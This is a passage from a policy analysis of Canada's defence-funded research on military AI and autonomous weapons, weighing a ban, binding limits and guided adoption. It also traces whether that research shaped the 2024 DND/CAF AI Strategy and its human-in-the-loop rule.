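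Marijan concluded that Canada needed its own policy on military AI and that the partners should talk to rivals as well as to each other. Russia had been uncooperative in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but Marijan argued that China's stated support for human control left some room for engagement, and that states rarely adopt norms they did not help write.

### The case for a ban

The 2017 letter called on Canada to announce support for a ban at that month's UN talks and to work for a treaty like the Ottawa Treaty on landmines, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI experts urge for global ban on killer robots*. Marijan also called for a ban in a January 2021 commentary, *Canada's efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*. It is unknown who funded the commentary, but it appeared in the same fiscal year that MINDS funded Project Ploughshares. The institute won another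 grant in 2024-25, so the public call for a ban evidently did not disqualify it.

The best argument for a ban is that governments find it easier to give up a weapon before their forces depend on it. The pledge that Bengio signed warned that one group acting alone could start an arms race that nobody has the tools to manage. Araya and King mostly favoured adopting military AI, but they expected governments to seek treaties in the long term like the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines. They thought the chance to negotiate might already be closing.

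The UN talks run by consensus, and Okello and Niazi recounted that in December 2021 Russia, the United States, India and Israel were chiefly responsible for blocking negotiations on binding rules. Supporters of a ban can point to the landmine treaty, which Canada and its partners negotiated outside that forum without waiting for the major powers. Inspectors can find and count landmines, but a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be the same aircraft with different software settings, so a treaty would need some way to tell them apart.

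Okello and Niazi also called the spread of these weapons inevitable and warned that a total ban could leave a legal void. Neither point is persuasive against a ban on some autonomous weapons, because the laws of war would still govern the rest, and states have banned other weapons already in wide use. Their advice was also inconsistent, since they first told Canada not to try to prohibit the development of autonomous weapons and later told it to build a coalition for a treaty banning them.

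### The case for binding limits

A government could instead permit some autonomous weapons and restrict their use by law. It might allow the drone to search only for tanks, in an area without civilians, for an hour at a time. Few civilian vehicles look like a tank, so limiting the targets to tanks would provide much of the protection for civilians.

The strongest argument for limits is that Canada could impose them on itself now. Gupta observed that the Canadian military already reviews new weapons for compliance with the laws of war, and wanted those reviews to define and quantify the required human control before the military buys anything. The obvious objection is that an opponent without such limits could react faster. Gupta answered that Canada should also promote its rule in NATO and at the UN, which would help only to the extent that others adopted it.

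Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Article 36 Reviews*, reported on the SIPRI weapons-review conference that the Defence Engagement Program had helped to fund. Cyber weapons, AI and human enhancement turned out to pose similar difficulties for reviewers despite their technical differences. Reviews are also a patchy safeguard, since only a limited number of states were known to have a review mechanism at the time.

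The British organisation Article 36 recognised the weakness of relying on national reviews alone. Its April 2016 briefing for diplomats recorded doubts among civil society groups and some states that better reviews were the best approach to autonomous weapons (Article 36, 2016). In *Evaluating 'meaningful human control' in weapon review processes*, it proposed that states first agree on a new international law requiring human control, then use national reviews to apply it. This order makes sense because, without a common rule, two countries could review the same drone, reach opposite conclusions, and both claim to have met their obligations. The paper's subject matches the organisation's 2016-17 grant from the Defence Engagement Program, but it is unknown whether the grant paid for the paper or the briefing.

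Limits on weapons would miss software that starts out as a civilian product. A drone's matching program, for example, might come from a company that counts cars for city planners. *Mapping the Path to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation in Canada* (Dragusin, 2023), a MINDS-funded brief in the Waterloo series, addresses this problem. Its nine recommendations include stricter rules for riskier systems, independent auditors, attention to Canadian companies' exports, and consultation with groups including industry and Indigenous experts.

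Most of these would improve any AI law. The attention to exports comes closest to preventing unintended uses in warfare, but Dragusin did not specify what a company would have to check before a sale. Dragusin also described the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as already passed, but Parliament never passed it, so Canada lacked the legal foundation for the brief's proposals.

### The case for adoption under clear guidance

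Khursheed (2023) argued in *Canada Needs to Develop Policy on the Use of AI-Based Weapons* that clear guidelines would encourage innovation as well as responsible use. In this two-page brief, also from the Waterloo series and funded by MINDS, Khursheed proposed a joint committee of defence and foreign affairs officials and common standards with NATO allies. A company deciding whether to develop the drone would benefit from knowing the rules early. But Khursheed did not say what the rules should be, and a committee could agree on guidelines that permit almost anything.

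Salt argued more fully for adoption. He or she reasoned that Canada will face military AI whatever it decides, because no treaty limits the technology and even small groups can obtain it. Canada's forces are also short of people, and their new ships, aircraft and sensors will collect far more data. Salt added that allies are adopting AI, and that Canada will struggle to operate with them or sell to them if its regulations differ too much from theirs. Salt wrote for Triple Helix, a MINDS network, but the paper lists no grant, so it is unknown whether MINDS funded it.

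Little of Salt's paper is about ethics. Salt called mistakes during experimentation an acceptable risk, mainly when discussing AI for office work. That is reasonable for a program that summarises documents, since a clerk can correct a bad summary, but the argument does not apply to a drone that has already fired. Salt also wanted people to make final decisions when an organisation uses language models. Applying that requirement to weapons would rule out the drone as described.

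Guidance could still be effective if governments made it specific. Goussac and Boulanin recommended that states publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, required documents and test procedures. For the drone, a government might specify the confidence level a match must reach before the software may attack, and how many false matches in testing would end the contract. Officials would then have to decide openly how many mistaken attacks they would accept.

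## How the research reached defence policy

MINDS gives scholars several ways to bring their arguments about autonomous weapons to the officials who write the rules. In the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database, the stated goal of Targeted Engagement Grants is "informing current and future defence policy-thinking". That is a modest goal, since research can inform officials' thinking without changing policy.

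### The routes into the department

Every grant recipient sends the department a final report. The department does not include these reports in its public list of funded projects, so outsiders can learn what officials received only if the scholar also publishes it.

Expert briefings are easier to trace. They are held on request, so their topics are a rough guide to what officials want to hear about. The program hosted 15 briefings in 2023-24, and none of the titles that the Department of National Defence listed mentions AI. The closest is "The Fight for the World's Most Critical Technology", which is also the subtitle of a well-known book about computer chips.

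AI is missing from the 2024-25 themes too. The Department of National Defence counted 10 briefings that year in one part of its annual report and 11 in another, and four of them were about Taiwan. Yet grant applicants named emerging technology more often than any other subject. Scholars were apparently more interested in writing about technology than officials were in requesting briefings on it, though officials may have had all the AI advice they wanted from the department's own scientists.

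The multi-year networks also brief officials directly. In 2024-25, they held 36 briefings and roundtables with the Defence Team, up from 27 the year before, gave 446 media interviews and produced 422 publications. Triple Helix, the network closest to AI, hosted a conference on AI and Canadian defence and ran a foresight workshop with the army, navy and air force teams that plan future forces. The workshop probably had a better chance than the conference of influencing defence policy, because those teams help decide what the forces will ask for.

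In 2023 the MINDS networks and the policy branch held a two-day conference, the "Meeting of the MINDS". It was meant to improve the transfer of knowledge and help the networks reach policy-makers, according to the annual report of the Canadian Defence and Security Network, which organised the conference. Nine networks took part, and one roundtable covered technological change. Bill Matthews, the deputy minister who later co-signed the foreword to the department's AI strategy, also spoke. Concordia's network, the only one in MINDS devoted to AI, missed the program's main effort to connect its scholars with policy staff because its funding had ended.

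The network's organisers reported that their MINDS-funded work on NATO centres of excellence "greatly informed" the launch of NATO's climate security centre in Montreal. This is their own judgement, but they identified both the research and the result. The department's annual reports contain no such example for AI.

Those reports are self-assessments. In the 2023-24 edition, the head of the policy branch wrote that MINDS continued to show a "positive impact on policymaking", but did not name a policy it had changed. Staff planned to refine their performance measures to cover dialogue with experts, the training of young scholars and public understanding of defence, none of which requires a change in policy.

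The Department of National Defence planned to begin evaluating MINDS in 2025-26, as federal policy requires for a program of its size. Stephen Saideman, who directs the Canadian Defence and Security Network and depends partly on MINDS money, confirmed in January that the program was "under review" in *Seven Years of CDSN-Ing?* (Saideman, 2026). No results appear to be public yet.

### What the AI Strategy promises

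Any influence of this research would most likely appear in the DND/CAF AI Strategy, which the Department of National Defence (2024) launched in March 2024. The department commits to becoming "AI-enabled" by 2030. Most importantly for weapons, it states in the strategy's guiding principles that applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop".

The strategy does not define "the loop", but in the usual sense a human "in" the loop approves each attack, while a human "on" the loop supervises and can stop it. On that reading, Canada has ruled out a drone that finds and attacks vehicles without approval, even if its commander can stop it. Engen found that the forces' earlier statements kept humans "in or on" the loop, which would allow such a drone. So the 2024 wording is stricter, if its drafters intended the distinction.

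Most of the ethical commitments are in a separate part, published online as the Department of National Defence's *Line of Effort 3*. Officials are to give ethical concerns the same weight as technical ones and build ethical requirements into every stage of a system's life, from design to retirement. If software takes over part of a task that relied on human judgement, they must justify and document that choice and make sure someone can trace and explain the resulting decisions.

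The department observed that many organisations have written AI principles but "most have failed to communicate how to put them into practice". To avoid this, it assigned its new AI Centre to write ethics principles, operating practices and a framework for assessing risk. The strategy itself contains none of these in finished form. For example, it does not tell engineers how many false matches a targeting program may make.

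Outside scholars appear mainly in the part on partnerships. The department lists MINDS and its technology program, IDEaS, as existing ways to work with universities and industry, and adds that defence "has much to learn" from civil society and from academics outside technical fields. It also wants more hackathons, design sessions with start-ups and staff exchanges. The department therefore plans to use MINDS as one way to get advice in future, but this is little evidence of whether it used the advice it had already paid for.

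### Testing for influence

Readers can distinguish influence from coincidence by checking whether the research came before the policy, whether the policy or anyone who drafted it cites the research, and whether the policy contains an idea that officials could have found only in that research.

Much of the funded work probably came too late to influence the strategy. Officials had a nearly final draft by mid-2022, though it wasn't signed for about another 18 months. The Waterloo students' briefs came out in 2023, and the later CIGI, SIPRI and BASIC grants all started after the draft. The final version refers to a 2023 federal code on generative AI, so the drafters did reopen the text, and a late paper had a small chance of influencing it. Branka Marijan's 2021 report for Project Ploughshares and the Concordia briefing notes of 2020 and 2021 had a better chance.

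In a funded report that came out before the strategy, Marijan recommended that Canada and its allies discuss military AI with rivals as well as with each other. The strategy matches this recommendation fairly closely. In it, the department promises to work with "other nations" on confidence-building measures and to open channels for communication about accidents and unexpected behaviour by AI systems. It mentions its "security partners" separately, so "other nations" could well include rivals.

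The case for influence is weaker on the other two questions. The strategy cites no MINDS-funded study, and no drafter is known to have credited Marijan's report. That is weak evidence against influence, because government strategies seldom cite scholars. More importantly, the idea wasn't unique to the report. Rival states have used hotlines and other confidence-building measures since the Cold War, and any diplomat could have suggested them for AI. Marijan may have influenced the passage, but the public record does not show it.

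One Concordia note made a more unusual proposal, for specialised military AI inspectors. If the department had created such a corps, that would have been stronger evidence that the research influenced policy. Instead, the strategy relies on existing watchdogs, such as the Privacy Commissioner and the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency.

The alternative explanation is that scholars and officials were drawing on the same official texts. The strategy names several, including the 2019 federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making and NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI in defence. NATO's principles already covered accountability, explainability and bias. Marijan's report mostly compared allied governments' documents, so some overlap with the strategy was almost guaranteed.

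The federal directive had a visible influence on the strategy. The strategy cites the directive, which came first, and repeats its way of classifying risks, which covers people's rights, health and economic interests, and the sustainability of an ecosystem. Ecosystem sustainability is an unusual concern in a military document, which suggests that it was taken from the civilian rules. There is no comparable evidence of influence from MINDS-funded work on AI.

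The department used the directive's categories without necessarily accepting its authority. Engen recounted that the department had used two AI hiring services to help shortlist executives without filing the required risk assessment. A spokesperson said in 2021 that the software had not made the final decisions. Engen answered that such assessments are meant to catch other problems too, and that a machine making the final decision is not the main one. The same is true of weapons, where an officer can approve every strike and still rely on a bad list of targets.

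The department softened its wording after the 2022 draft that Engen read. That draft warned that "many" defence uses of AI "will" fall outside the guidance of the Treasury Board Secretariat, the central agency behind the directive. The final text says that "some" uses "may" do so. Where no rule applies, the branches must work out guidance together. For targeting software, that could leave much of the guidance to the people who want to use it.

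### The CIGI workshops

The clearest documented link between outside experts and the AI Strategy is a series of online workshops held outside MINDS. The Centre for International Governance Innovation ran them with Defence Research and Development Canada, the department's research agency, between fall 2021 and winter 2022. The agency initiated the series and paid for the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence for Defence and Security* (Araya 2022). One of its stated aims was to contribute to the AI strategy the department was then developing.

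The three themes were semi-autonomous systems, cybersecurity, and command and control across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Participants from the department, the forces, other parts of government and research institutions discussed what it would take to build "a trusted, explainable AI for military operations". They covered data quality, bias, teamwork between people and machines, and the ethics of autonomous systems.

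CIGI has also received MINDS grants, so it is easy to credit the wrong program. The workshops had an advantage over those grants because they took place just before officials finished the draft, and the agency that requested them wanted the results for it. A MINDS applicant, by contrast, proposes a project under a broad Policy Challenge without knowing whether anyone will need the results when they are ready.

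The workshops' stated aim does not show that they influenced the strategy. The strategy does not cite them, and "trusted" and "explainable" were common words in AI policy by 2021. The workshops took place early enough to influence the strategy and had a declared connection to it, and no MINDS project on AI ethics can be shown to meet both conditions. But nobody outside the department can trace any sentence in the strategy to the workshops.

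### Good thinking in separate offices

Engen's 2023 study suggests why useful research might not spread widely. Engen concluded that the Canadian military had already done much of the "intellectual heavy lifting" on how to approach AI. The army had written about machines and soldiers working together, the navy had a digital strategy, and special forces had their own data program. But the units developed, funded and used AI with few connections to the rest of the organisation.

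The department's structure is part of the cause. It consists of dozens of semi-autonomous branches whose heads answer only to the deputy minister, the chief of the defence staff, or both. Engen called this system "balkanized". In its own strategy, the department conceded that its AI work was fragmented and lacked a roadmap.

The policy branch runs MINDS, while the research agency initiated the CIGI workshops and the Digital Transformation Office is responsible for planning how to carry out the AI Strategy. A scholar's report on human control might therefore reach an interested policy officer but not the person writing requirements for a drone. The department says it developed the strategy across branches, so some reports may have reached other branches, but funding recipients have no way to tell.

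Engen was fairly positive about MINDS. In his chapter on funding, he called the Collaborative Networks particularly important and argued that the great advantage of both MINDS and IDEaS is that they make many small payments. Federal projects worth less than $10 million avoid much of the oversight that slows ordinary defence purchases. Engen expected the procurement system to hold back AI for years.

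Avoiding procurement delays helps a company testing new software, but it matters less for ethics research, because a $50,000 study wouldn't get stuck in the procurement system anyway. The usual problem is that once the grant ends, no official is responsible for turning the study's findings into a rule. Funding many small projects can make this worse, because someone has to read all the studies.

### Canada's position since the strategy

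Scholars can also speak directly to Parliament, without going through the department. Marijan told the House of Commons defence committee that Canada had "sat on the sidelines" of international talks on autonomous weapons and hadn't contributed much, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. She blamed a lack of resources at the defence and foreign affairs departments. She also wanted Canada to play a larger part in the separate summits on responsible military AI.

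The government has been more active in that second set. It supported a "Call to Action" at the first summit in February 2023, and in September 2024 the defence minister endorsed the next summit's "Blueprint for Action". The minister also announced that the AI Centre was operating and repeated the promise of a framework for responsible use, according to the Department of National Defence's *Minister of National Defence Remarks at the Responsible AI in the Military* (2024).

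This only partly answers Marijan. The blueprint is not binding, and the minister did not mention autonomous weapons in the speech. Canada could endorse every text on responsible use and still do little in the UN talks about which weapons to prohibit. Her criticism of Canada's silence in those talks therefore still holds, although the government could fairly reply that it has taken part in the discussions on responsible use.

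Canada has not changed its rule on lethal force since the strategy, but the pressure on it has grown. Reevely (2026) reports in *For Canada, the march of the killer robots is getting hard to avoid* that the US government moved in early 2026 to cut the AI company Anthropic out of military supply chains after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. A spokesperson for Canada's defence department defended keeping a human in the loop, who can challenge biased data and be held accountable.

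Canadian experts disagreed about whether the rule can last. Daniel Araya, who wrote the report on the CIGI workshops, told Reevely that automated warfare is "inevitable" because AI is too fast for people to mediate. He called this dangerous and wanted Canada to broker international limits. Leah West, a Carleton professor and former military officer, was less troubled by autonomy where only combatants are in range, but she objected to using today's systems among civilians. West also argued that people who give a machine the freedom to attack remain responsible for what it does, even if they don't understand how it works.

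West's argument shows a weakness in how people describe Canada's position. The NATO Association of Canada's *AI and Warfare* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 panel in Toronto that included an adviser from the department's AI Centre. The position stated there was that a human must always be responsible for lethal outcomes. An officer who launches a drone and lets it choose its targets could be responsible in that sense without being in the loop. The panel summary is not evidence that Canada has relaxed its rule. But if the promised framework requires only that a human be responsible, it will permit weapons that the strategy appears to forbid.

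The panellists also warned about "rubber stamping", in which operators keep formal authority but approve whatever the software recommends. They pointed to Canadian work on testing, bias screening and oversight. Those measures would matter more than the slogan, provided the department sets standards strict enough for a system to fail.

### Does defence money narrow the questions?

When a military pays for research on its own conduct, people may suspect that scholars will avoid awkward conclusions. Contributors to the Network of Strategic Analysis, which MINDS also funds, have called the relationship between academics and defence practitioners "complex and occasionally tense", because the two professions have different goals. For example, a scholar may want to show that a policy is wrong when the official reading the study has to defend it.

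There is good evidence that critics can get funding. Project Ploughshares won a second MINDS grant after its public call for a ban, and the earlier program paid Article 36, another campaigner for new law. In 2021, while the defence department was reviewing his network's grant application, Saideman published an article calling for the minister to be fired. The network received MINDS money around that time, and the department has funded it since.

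The same director's experience also shows how funding can steer research without silencing anyone. His network took up global health, supply chains and domestic emergencies when those were on the MINDS list. In November 2024 Saideman wrote that its next application would "focus on other stuff as DND's priorities have shifted". He is plainly not afraid of the department, but he still changed topics when its priorities changed. The network also had a seven-year grant from a research council that let it pursue other questions, an option a young scholar of AI ethics may not have.

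Project Ploughshares' record fits this pattern. It was free to include criticism in its MINDS-funded work, and did. But none of the five MINDS ethics grants had the stated purpose of deciding whether Canada should support a ban. Perhaps nobody applied to study that, or perhaps potential applicants read the Policy Challenges and wrote safer proposals. The grants MINDS awarded suggest that the department tolerates critics well enough and influences their work mostly through what it asks them to study.
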